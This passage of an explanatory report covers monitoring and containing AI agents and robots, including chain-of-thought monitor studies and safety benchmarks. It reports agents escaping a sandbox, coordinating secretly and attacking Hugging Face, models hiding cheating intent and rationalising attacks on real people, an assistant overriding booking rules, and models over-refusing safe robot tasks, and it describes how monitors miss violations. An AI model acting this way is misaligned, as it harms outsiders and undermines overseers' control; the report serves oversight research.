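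Even without access to the agent's reasoning, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the second tasks that needed many visible steps. They mostly failed when the agent could work out the answer without visible steps and only had to write a short answer in a file. Some monitors also described an odd action correctly but classified it as harmless. When the reasoning was hidden, the more capable an agent was relative to its monitor, the more often it escaped detection. A hospital that buys an expensive agent and a cheap monitor is therefore likely to miss more.

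METR calls these results early. It used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and most agents behaved in obviously suspicious ways. Nobody had trained the agents to conceal their reasoning, and they often discussed the side task openly there. The 28-point difference therefore shows how much it helps to read an agent's reasoning when the agent makes little effort to hide anything in it.

Guan and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour. They gave their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.25, the monitor's scores were middling with only actions and final answers, much higher with only the chain of thought, and generally highest with everything. They conclude that monitorability is generally quite low when the monitor has only actions or short chains of thought.

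However, many of these tests require a monitor to work out why a model gave an answer, such as whether a patient's opinion swayed it. Tool calls and answers rarely contain that information. Other tests, such as those in which a model sabotages code, are closer to what the hospital needs. The overall score combines both kinds of test, so it probably overstates how much reading the reasoning helps an overseer who only wants to know whether an action is harmful.

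Guan and colleagues also found two ways to improve a weak monitor. Letting it reason for longer helped, especially when it could read the agent's chain of thought. In many of the tests, asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies also helped. The hospital could ask the supply agent why it had closed the delivery before the robot arrived. This would take little effort, but it relies on the agent being candid again.

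The gain also depends on the kind of harm. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry group of leading AI developers, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, and calls it "not a silver bullet". An agent can write a false log entry with almost no reasoning, so checking the entry against the robot's position may be more dependable than reading the agent's reasoning.

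Monitors that see only actions are also becoming less effective. AISI reported in December 2026 that recent models got past them more often than earlier ones did, in up to 45% of actual attempts compared with under 15%. However, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) notes that this was in the weakest simulated setting, with safeguards switched off and refusals excluded, and that the monitor caught nearly all the most complex attempts.

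### When the reasoning misled a monitor

In one test, however, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the agent's reasoning. AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation, according to Exame's report on the GPT-6.2 Astra system card. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the agent's actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

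The card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. Any explanation is a guess, but the differences between this simulation and the earlier studies make some guesses more plausible than others.

One likely difference is what the agent wrote. In METR's study, the reasoning often amounted to a confession, because the agent had been told to do something the monitor would recognise as wrong. In the simulation, the agent may have written an excuse. If the monitor sees only that the supply agent closed a delivery while the robot was forty metres away, the contradiction is clear. If it also reads that the position signal often lags and the robot has probably arrived, it may let the entry pass. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research that suggests a similar weakness.

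AISI has found such excuses in another model. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports on AISI's study of an incident in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond a test and targeted outsiders. When researchers gave the model evidence that a target was a real person, it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated and carried on. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. In some cases, it acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning could mislead a monitor even if the model didn't write it for that purpose.

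The monitor might also have become more lenient towards everyone. The miss rates alone don't rule this out. Suppose, with invented false-alarm rates, that the monitor wrongly flagged 40% of harmless records when it saw only actions, but 5% when it also saw the reasoning. By Guan and colleagues' measure, its scores would be almost the same:

Actions only: 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.49

Actions and reasoning: 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47

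In that case, the monitor would have been about as good at telling harmful records from harmless ones with the reasoning as without it, and a lower threshold might restore many of the lost catches. METR avoided this uncertainty by keeping false alarms at 5%.

AISI says models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. But GPT-6.2 Astra was the monitor in both conditions, so a shared blind spot about actions can't explain the difference between them. For a shared blind spot to explain it, the monitor would have to be especially likely to accept excuses written by a related model. That may happen in some cases, but not in all of them, since METR's 28-point gain also came from OpenAI models monitoring an OpenAI model.

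The monitor probably didn't have too much to read, either. Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did best when they saw everything, although weaker monitors in METR's study tended to overlook things in longer records.

A hospital could protect itself without knowing the cause by running two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that sees both the actions and the reasoning, and responding if either raises an alarm. A violation would then get through only if both monitors missed it. At the rates in AISI's simulation, both would miss at most 19% of violations, or about 10% if their misses were unrelated. Running both would take more computing power and produce more false alarms.

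The result may not be typical of GPT-6 Astra's successor either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape by the new model.

### Late reviews and shared blind spots

A monitor can read everything and still catch a problem too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the research group SaferAI. They applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, whose description they pieced together from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published.

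In mid-2026, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the work of its internal programming agents, but it reviewed each session about 30 minutes after the session ended. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning could arrive after a colleague had accepted the agent's code. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee a high c, because c excludes late catches.

Whether a 30-minute delay is too long depends on the harm. If a monitor flags the false delivery to ward 6 at 2:59, the night manager still has three hours to bring saline before the ward runs out. If the robot hits a patient at 2:29, an alert at 2:59 can help investigators but comes too late to prevent the collision.

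Developers can instead hold each action until a monitor has checked it, but this slows the agent and adds expense. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers for rule-breaking output can raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. Storing the records is also expensive. A bank that uses agents to take on new clients would have to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and several companies may each hold part of the data. Agents are also doing more things that need checking. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that can act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

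People who review an agent's work usually also get the agent's explanation of it. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, even a sharp reviewer tends to accept the purpose the agent states, so the review becomes less independent. A plausible chain of thought may have had the same effect on the automated monitor in AISI's simulation. Reviewers could reduce the problem by judging the work before they read the explanation, though this would take longer.

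According to the analysis, monitoring can also weaken gradually as an agent writes more of a company's code, because the agent also writes more of the tests and documents that people use to decide what is normal. If it regularly overlooks one kind of mistake, its tests will miss that mistake too. Monitoring rules can also become outdated when a company switches to a new model, since they stay the same until someone updates them. Staff may drop a rule because it has never flagged anything, even though the harm it is meant to catch might occur only once in several years.

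One study found that developers' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit has finished, but no role that would withdraw it afterwards. The study relies on public documents, so someone inside a company may still have this job. A monitor's alarm is of little use if the person who receives it has no authority to stop the agent.

A monitor that reviews one agent at a time can easily miss what agents arrange between them, such as the supply agent's request to skip an arrival confirmation. Even a single agent's record can be split up during a long task, because the agent summarises its earlier work when it runs out of space and continues from the summary. A monitor that starts from the summary has only the agent's own account of what came before. OpenAI's investigating agent can read the full history, but it starts only after the reviewing model flags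 something.

Shared blind spots are hard to avoid because developers have good reasons to choose a monitor similar to the agent. METR's results suggest that a monitor should be about as capable as the agent, and a developer's most capable model is often the agent itself or a closely related model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one leading agent to monitor another as typical. A model from a different company might make different mistakes, but that company would then process the agent's unedited reasoning. OpenAI restricted this for both METR and AISI.

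Training an agent not to write about cheating can backfire. In OpenAI's 2025 study, a model penalised for thoughts about cheating continued to cheat in most cases but hid its intent. A developer can safely use a monitor's alarm to stop an action or start an investigation, but using it to penalise what the agent wrote may leave the monitor with less evidence to find later.

### The Hugging Face incident

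In July 2026, several of these gaps appeared in a single incident. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model, using many agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Diario TI reports that they reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data.

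In its 26 August report on the Hugging Face incident, METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board was rebuilt after being wiped. A monitor that read one agent's record at a time would have seen only a small part of this exchange.

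OpenAI's monitors didn't raise the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI was late to discover this because it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these internal evaluations.

OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective tests, it believed the safeguards it used at the time for released products would have prevented the incident. It also replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During the July incident, an alert that early would have left plenty of time to act.

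The replay is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no one has published an independent validation. The company had also expanded the system after studying this incident, so it was testing the monitors on a case it already knew. The September alert is better evidence that the monitors work on new cases, although that breach was much smaller.

Records of the agents' reasoning were most useful after the incident, when METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems, investigated it independently. Infobae quotes Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who led its inquiry, as saying that the work would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts. Investigators can use action logs to establish which machines the agents reached and when, but they usually have to infer why.

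METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. The motive affects the remedy, because OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answers if the agents had wanted them. Agents that attack outsiders to learn how a test works may do so in other tests too, and OpenAI lists hard tasks with no safe way out among the conditions behind the incident. If the model had written little or nothing before it acted, investigators would still have known which servers were involved and when, but they would have had much less evidence of the agents' motive.

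## Checking a robot's actions before they cause harm

A robot's monitor has to detect a dangerous movement before it does harm, because a record that helps investigators after an attack on a computer system does little for a patient whom a robot has already hit. Monitoring a robot is also harder than monitoring software commands, because the danger often comes from something in the room that isn't included in the command.

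### The same words in a different room

Telling a robot to "put it in the oven" is safe if the object is a casserole and dangerous if it is a sealed tin, even though the command is the same and the arm's movement may be almost the same. The safety of a software command also depends on context, such as which file is being deleted, but a software monitor can usually look up the file and get an exact answer. A robot's monitor has to work out from camera images what the object is, what it contains and who is nearby. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models understand such physical risks. Its examples include a box too heavy to lift and a cup of hot coffee that a robot shouldn't hand to a child.

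In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) present a model that checks a robot's next step for danger. They acknowledge that it can miss a hazard the camera doesn't show, such as a lit stove just out of view.

Harmless steps can combine into a harmful result. Suppose the hospital's two-armed robot stands a plant on a windowsill and later plugs in a power strip on the floor beneath it. Neither step hurts anyone, but the next time the robot waters the plant, water may run into the strip. A monitor can catch the danger just before the robot pours if the camera shows the strip. Otherwise, the monitor needs a record that the robot plugged in the strip there.

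The watering would be safe if the robot moved the strip first, so the order of the steps also matters. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated homes to test whether agents took such precautions at the right point, before or after a risky step. Having the agents reason about safety could improve how well they did this, but often made them less likely to finish the task.

### How far a robot moves during a check

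A robot that keeps moving while its action is checked travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the time the check takes. The table assumes a speed of 1 metre per second, which is brisk for a delivery robot in a corridor.

| Check | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation within one control cycle | 0.02 s | 2 cm |
| EMBGuard, smaller version | 0.54 s | 54 cm |
| EMBGuard, larger version | 0.72 s | 72 cm |
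| Language-model monitor with a two-second verdict | 2 s | 2 m |
| Person who needs ten seconds to decide | 10 s | 10 m |

In each control cycle, the robot's software reads its sensors and adjusts its motors. At 50 cycles a second, a safety check that takes two seconds lasts 100 cycles. The robot also needs distance to brake, and the gap closes twice as fast if a patient is walking towards it at the same speed.

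A slow check should therefore run before the robot starts moving. If the monitor holds the instruction "put the saline on the second shelf" for two seconds, it only delays the hospital's work. But the approval is based on an earlier camera image, so it is out of date if a patient reaches for the shelf after the arm has started moving.

A language model can still be useful during a movement if the danger builds up slowly enough. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model watching a video identifies a coming electric shock and estimates that the last possible time to intervene is 3.5 seconds into the video. A monitor that needs two seconds to respond would have to start by the 1.5-second mark. But if a patient's hand slips under a descending gripper, there may be time only for a simple calculation, such as checking whether the nearest person is closer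 than a fixed minimum distance.

Checking every small movement with a language model would make a robot much slower. A VLA that normally makes 3 to 5 movements a second would make about one if it had to wait for EMBGuard before each movement.

The alternative is to let the robot move while a model watches. Google's planner Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, follows continuous video and directs VLAs as tools. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. They also tested how precisely it can find a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which doesn't include any delay in responding. A robot moving at 1 metre a second covers almost a metre in that time. Google DeepMind describes its models' ability to stop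 when people approach as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Choosing the right response

A fast check is useful only if it is accurate. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the judgment of sixteen models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, factories, clinics and public places. In 1,092 of these, the model sees one image, and in the other 540 it sees two to eight images of a task in progress.

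The model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the longer tasks, it can also try to recover from a failure itself or call a person. After choosing, the model must identify the risk and propose the next action. An answer counts as complete only if every part that applies is right, so a model that refuses for the wrong reason fails.

The table gives results for seven of the models on the longer tasks. The last column shows the share of safe tasks in which the model did not go ahead.

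| Model | Complete answers | Agreed to a harmful request | Held back on a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 2.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% | 5.1% | 22.8% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 16.9% | 60.8% | 24.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

The leading commercial models almost never agreed to a harmful request, but they often held back when nothing was wrong. Every percentage in the last column is a multiple of 1/57, so that column probably covers only 57 tasks, and small differences in it mean little.

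The models in the last two rows, which were developed for robots, did much worse. Both chose the right response less than 30% of the time, the score a model would get by always answering "go ahead with precautions". Their size may matter more than their purpose, since Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, agreed to 78.5% of the harmful requests. This is a problem for robot makers because small models are the ones that fit on a robot's own computer.

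Cui and colleagues tried to improve two small models by training them on 40,000 examples. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, gave complete answers on 27.4% of the longer tasks, up from 13.1%, and stopped agreeing to harmful requests altogether. But the share of safe tasks on which it held back rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. It also called a person in 55.6% of the cases it should have handled alone, up from 7.1%. If the hospital used such a model, the night manager would spend much of the shift answering unnecessary calls from the robot.

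The test has some weaknesses. A video generator made all the scenes, and another model, GPT-5, scored the answers, although it agreed with human experts about 93% of the time. OpenAI models also helped to write and review the tasks, which could have favoured other OpenAI models. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was not used to write or review the tasks and still came first among the five models that the researchers rescored with other judges. More seriously, models could partly guess the answers from the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image tasks completely right without seeing the image, and 50.3% with it.

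On the longer tasks, the same model's score fell from 57.4% to 43.1% when it saw only the latest image, and to 44.4% when it saw the earlier images in the wrong order. A monitor that looks at one image at a time would lose the same information.

### Missing a hazard and ignoring one

A robot that doesn't notice a hazard may need better cameras or more training in what is dangerous. If a robot notices the hazard and carries on anyway, those remedies won't help, and something outside the model may have to stop it.

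The detailed EmbodiSafety results separate some of these failures. Out of every 100 of the longer tasks that needed precautions, GPT-6 Astra did the following:

- In 30, it chose the wrong kind of response.
- In 4, it chose to take precautions but misidentified the risk.
- In 18, it identified the risk but handled it badly, because its next action was wrong or it left out more than half the precautions.
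- In 48, it got everything right.

When Astra chose the right kind of response, it more often mishandled the risk than misidentified it, which was rare. The 30 cases with the wrong response could involve either error, because the researchers checked a model's account of the risk only if its response was right. Handling a risk badly is also different from disregarding it, since a robot that takes two of the five precautions it needs has at least tried to prevent harm.

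*AGENTSAFE*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests more directly whether models act on what they see. It tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,350 hazardous tasks in a simulator, using 9,900 instructions. It scored perception, planning and execution separately, and concludes that the models systematically failed to turn their recognition of hazards into safe plans and actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from an earlier version of the test, in which the model Step-v1-8k perceived scenes well but refused almost nothing.

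According to *AGENTSAFE*'s supplement, the perception score measures how accurately a model identifies objects. A model can recognise a knife and a person without understanding that the instruction would bring them together, so the score doesn't establish that the model noticed the danger and acted anyway.

The planning score is also limited because it relies on readable reasoning. To calculate it, the researchers had GPT-4o read each agent's written thoughts and judge whether the agent had refused or made a workable plan. If an agent wrote no thoughts, they could still measure which objects it had found and what it did, but the test for ignored hazards would give them less evidence of whether it had considered the danger.

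Another way to separate the two failures is to tell a model what the hazard is and see whether it acts safely. Choi and colleagues did this with three planning models. They gave the planners the output of various safety checkers at the moment of danger, then compared the planners' next action with precautions chosen by people. The planners took a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the checker correctly identified both the type of risk and its source. This fell to 58.6% when the checker got only the source wrong, and to 28.4% when it got both wrong. The planners seem to have acted safely most of the time once they knew what the danger was, but the hazards that the checkers identified correctly may also have been the easiest to deal with.

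Newer models seem better at refusing plainly harmful requests. In a 2024 test called SafeAgentBench, agents rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous household instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. In October 2026, *Inspect Robots* gave six recent models four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and the harm in mutilating a human-shaped object is much easier to recognise than the harm in watering a plant above a power strip.

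Google's ASIMOV tests cover these less obvious dangers. ASIMOV-2.0 (2025) uses text, images and video, and includes limits specific to a robot's body, such as how much force it may use. Jindal and colleagues found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and had trouble keeping to these limits. Smaller models and those with less time to compute were typically less accurate, so the models that answer fast enough to stop a moving robot are more likely to be wrong. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints.

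*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a planner that directs VLAs can reject unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. The planner for the hospital's two-armed robot would have to make the same decisions.

### A guardrail for single steps

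A guardrail is a separate model or program that checks an agent's proposed action and can block it. EMBGuard, published in May 2026, is a guardrail for robots. It takes one image and a description of the next action, such as "water the plant", and classifies the action as risky or safe. If the action is risky, it also identifies one of seven types of risk and describes the hazard.

To make the training data, Choi and colleagues started with 2,400 dangerous situations and varied them in four ways:

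- The action triggers a hazard, as when the robot waters a plant above a power strip.
- There are several hazards, and different actions trigger different ones.
- The hazard is there, but the action avoids it, as when the robot moves the strip.
- The hazard is gone, so the same action is safe.

This variation matters because a model trained only on accidents could learn to raise an alarm whenever it sees a power strip. The final dataset had 15,100 pairs of images and actions, slightly more than half of them risky. An image generator made all the pictures. The researchers trained two small versions of the open model Qwen-3-VL on these pairs, with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

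The researchers tested the guardrails on 329 photographs of real places, including their own homes, and on 563 generated examples kept out of training. The table shows how often the guardrails correctly classified an action as risky or not.

| Model | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL-4B, without the extra training | 47.3% | 58.3% |
| EMBGuard-4B | 54.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 69.1% |
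| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 61.4% |

EMBGuard-4B came close to much larger models on the photographs and beat the two larger models in the table on the generated images. But none of these models did much better on the photographs than random guessing, which would get roughly 50% because about half the cases were risky. On a smaller sample, people were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% for both versions of EMBGuard.

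The larger models' main problem was over-blocking. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. If half the cases were risky and it caught every one of them, its accuracy would be:

(100% + 16.7%) / 2 ≈ 58.4%

This matches its score in the table, so Gemini apparently got the best result on the photographs by raising an alarm almost every time. It would score about 0.17 on Guan and colleagues' measure for software monitors, which is worse than the 0.25 for random guessing. In the hospital, a guardrail like this would block five of every six safe steps, so the staff would soon switch it off.

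In simulated household tasks, Gemini caught 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of the steps it flagged were risky. EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms, though another system caught a larger share of the risky steps.

General models also tended to report dangers that are easy to see, such as fire, electricity and sharp objects, and to overlook crushing, contamination and chemicals. EMBGuard was more balanced, which is valuable for a hospital robot because its moving arm creates a crushing hazard and contamination can be serious on a ward. But even when EMBGuard-4B correctly flagged a risk in a photograph, it identified the source only 14.6% of the time. A planner that relied on the model's explanation would often take the wrong precaution.

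### What goes unchecked in a VLA

EMBGuard checks actions described in text. Choi and colleagues state that it doesn't directly extend to continuous control by systems such as vision-language-action (VLA) models, which don't have to describe their movements in words.

EMBGuard could check the instruction "put the saline on the second shelf" against an image of the ward before the arm moves. If the hospital uses a single VLA for the whole job, that instruction may be the only text to check. If a planner divides the job into steps, EMBGuard could check the instruction for each step. In both designs, it approves only what the robot is supposed to do, and the robot's actual movements could still differ.

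The VLA still determines how the robot carries out the instruction. It might swing the arm across a bed, squeeze the bag until it bursts or pick up the wrong bag. Neither the instruction nor the image taken before the movement shows these details. Written reasoning from the controller would help only partly, because "close the gripper" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze.

A developer could use another model to describe each planned movement in words and have the guardrail check the description. The hospital would then depend on accurate descriptions and on both models being fast enough. A planner that monitors the movement on video, like Gemini Robotics ER 2, doesn't need these descriptions but can react only to what the video shows. It also has trouble tracking a task's progress. When Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five stages, the model identified the current stage 57.4% of the time.

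This gap would exist even if the planner wrote down all its reasoning honestly. The planner doesn't choose the arm's exact path or grip, so its reasoning can't reveal a mistake in them. The hospital therefore still needs limits on the arm's speed and force.

### Evidence from robots in use

Tests on images and in simulators can't establish how often robots with learned controllers hurt people. Choi and colleagues did not try EMBGuard on a physical robot, and Cui and colleagues leave tests with real robots to future work. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) comes closer to real use. In its safety test, the agent controls the robot directly and is scored on what physically happens in the simulation, not on what it writes. The exam covers 47 robots, from humanoids to aerial robots. It tests agents separately with access to everything in the simulator and with only the robot's sensors, which is all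 they would have on a ward.

EMBGuard and *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, draw on records from NEISS, a US system that collects data on injuries involving consumer products. These records help researchers choose realistic accidents to test, but they don't measure how often a robot would cause such accidents.

Parada writes that most robots still do narrow, repetitive tasks, either by following programmed sequences or under a person's remote control. Their accident records are therefore a poor guide to machines that choose their own movements. Google's newest VLAs seem not to have been in wide use in mid-2026. The company offered them to early-access partners, and according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), only selected trusted testers could use the version that runs on the robot itself. Other developers may have put more robots to work.

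Google made its planner more widely available to developers, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Under those terms, the hospital could not use the planner to direct a robot arm beside patients.

To measure the danger in real use, someone would have to count the hours such robots work near people, the injuries and the near misses. A short record without injuries would be weak evidence of safety. If a group of robots had worked 3,000 hours without injuring anyone, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a rate as high as one injury every 1,000 hours. At that rate, a robot working around the clock would injure someone about every six weeks.

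## Limits that do not depend on reading the reasoning

A hospital can't wait years for accident records before deciding whether a robot may work on a ward, but it can limit how much harm the robot is able to do. Factories have long limited machines this way, and security engineers do much the same with software. These limits apply whether or not an agent writes out its reasons. They reduce the number of harmful actions the agent can complete and the loss from each one, so they protect the hospital even when its monitors miss something.

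### Narrow permissions, and how they add up

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to give an agent only the access its task requires. The agent's credentials, the digital keys it uses to log in to other systems, should expire when the job ends. If the supply agent has no permission to delete patient records, the records system will reject the command whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or had a plan of its own.

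The main drawback of these limits is that someone has to work out which permissions the agent needs and keep them up to date. The agent gets stuck when its needs change, for example when the usual saline supplier runs out at night and the agent has no permission to order from another.

Permissions also fail when they are broader than the task. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to every part of the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Permissions can also become outdated if a system checks them only when the agent starts up and keeps relying on the result after circumstances change.

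Permissions that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. Suppose the supply agent starts with permission to place orders of up to £500 and update the delivery log. In March the hospital also lets it correct suppliers' details, because staff are tired of fixing addresses. In June it lets the agent pay invoices for anything the log shows as delivered. The agent can now change a supplier's bank account, order goods that never arrive, log them as delivered and pay for them. Without a cap on daily spending, the £500 limit doesn't help much, since 40 orders of £500 come to £20,000.

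The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation using it reviews that access only at the start, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis reported by Help Net Security found that exceptions to permissions accumulate through everyday decisions that each seem sensible.

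Finance departments deal with this by not letting the person who orders goods also confirm their arrival and pay for them. The guidance recommends dividing agents' roles in a similar way. A hospital could also review all of an agent's permissions whenever it adds a new one, and ask what the agent could do with the worst combination of them.

### Isolation and reversible changes

An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts what an agent's programs can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries for the company's programming agent, one around files and one around the network. Without the network boundary, the agent could still send out anything it can read, and without the file boundary, it could still damage every file on the machine. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system enforces both, so the agent can't get past them by ignoring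 an instruction.

Isolating an agent is difficult when its job requires contact with the outside world. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The supply agent has to reach its suppliers' websites, and it could send patients' names out of the hospital through the comments box on an order form. The sandbox may also have a flaw that the agent can exploit, as when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

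Making changes reversible limits the damage from harmful actions that other checks miss. The hospital could hold the agent's routine orders until the purchasing office opens, and keep earlier versions of the stock database so that staff can restore them. Reversibility also reduces the need for other checks. For example, Anthropic's programming agent can edit files inside a project without approval because programmers can review and undo those edits later. The drawbacks are delay, extra storage and the need for someone to notice a mistake while it can still be undone.

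Rollback works poorly outside the organisation's own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an August news report about a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse the removal.

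### Approval that people still pay attention to

An organisation can require a person's approval before an agent takes an action that nobody can reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that orders supplies could avoid the approval step by classifying its own orders as routine.

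If the hospital asked for approval of all 1,000 of the agent's daily actions, and each approval took 30 seconds, someone would spend more than eight hours a day approving them. That person would also stop reading the requests properly, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless. A better test was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one request during a programming session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

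Anthropic had a reason to publish these results, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer on a real project. But that doesn't easily explain the fall within a session, because they had little at stake from the start.

People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This supports requiring approval for only a few actions. If the night manager sees three requests in a shift, each showing the amount, the supplier and what will happen, she has a reasonable chance of noticing a bad one.

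### Records the agent cannot change

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, so that investigators can tell which agent did what and staff can cut off one without stopping the others. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. These measures make it harder for an agent to impersonate another or hide what it has done. They also add work and expense, because someone has to manage the keys and store logs that can become very large.

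Protected logs can still contain false information. The supply agent's job includes writing new entries in the delivery log, so protecting the old entries wouldn't have stopped it from closing the delivery to ward 6 at 2:29. The record of the robot's position is more useful because it comes from a source that the agent can't edit. The hospital could also have a delivery close only when a nurse scans the crate, which would take the nurse a few seconds and prevent the agent from making the false entry.

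The table applies the software limits to the supply agent.

| Measure | Setting for the supply agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Orders of up to £500 each and £3,000 a day, from approved suppliers, with access that expires after each shift | It orders too much of the wrong product within the limits |
| Isolation | No internet access except to approved suppliers | It puts patient information in an order |
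| Reversible changes | Routine orders wait until the purchasing office opens | Nobody notices the mistake before the supplier ships |
| Human approval | New suppliers, changes of bank account and orders above the limit | The manager approves without reading |
| Separate identity and protected logs | Its own login, no editing of past entries, and a nurse's scan to close a delivery | The logs are accurate, but nobody checks them |

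### Limits on speed, force and space

Robots can have limits even further from the model's control. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot run by an AI model into parts. The model plans and selects actions, and separate parts turn each action into motion commands and drive the motors. A limit in those later parts applies to every action the model selects.

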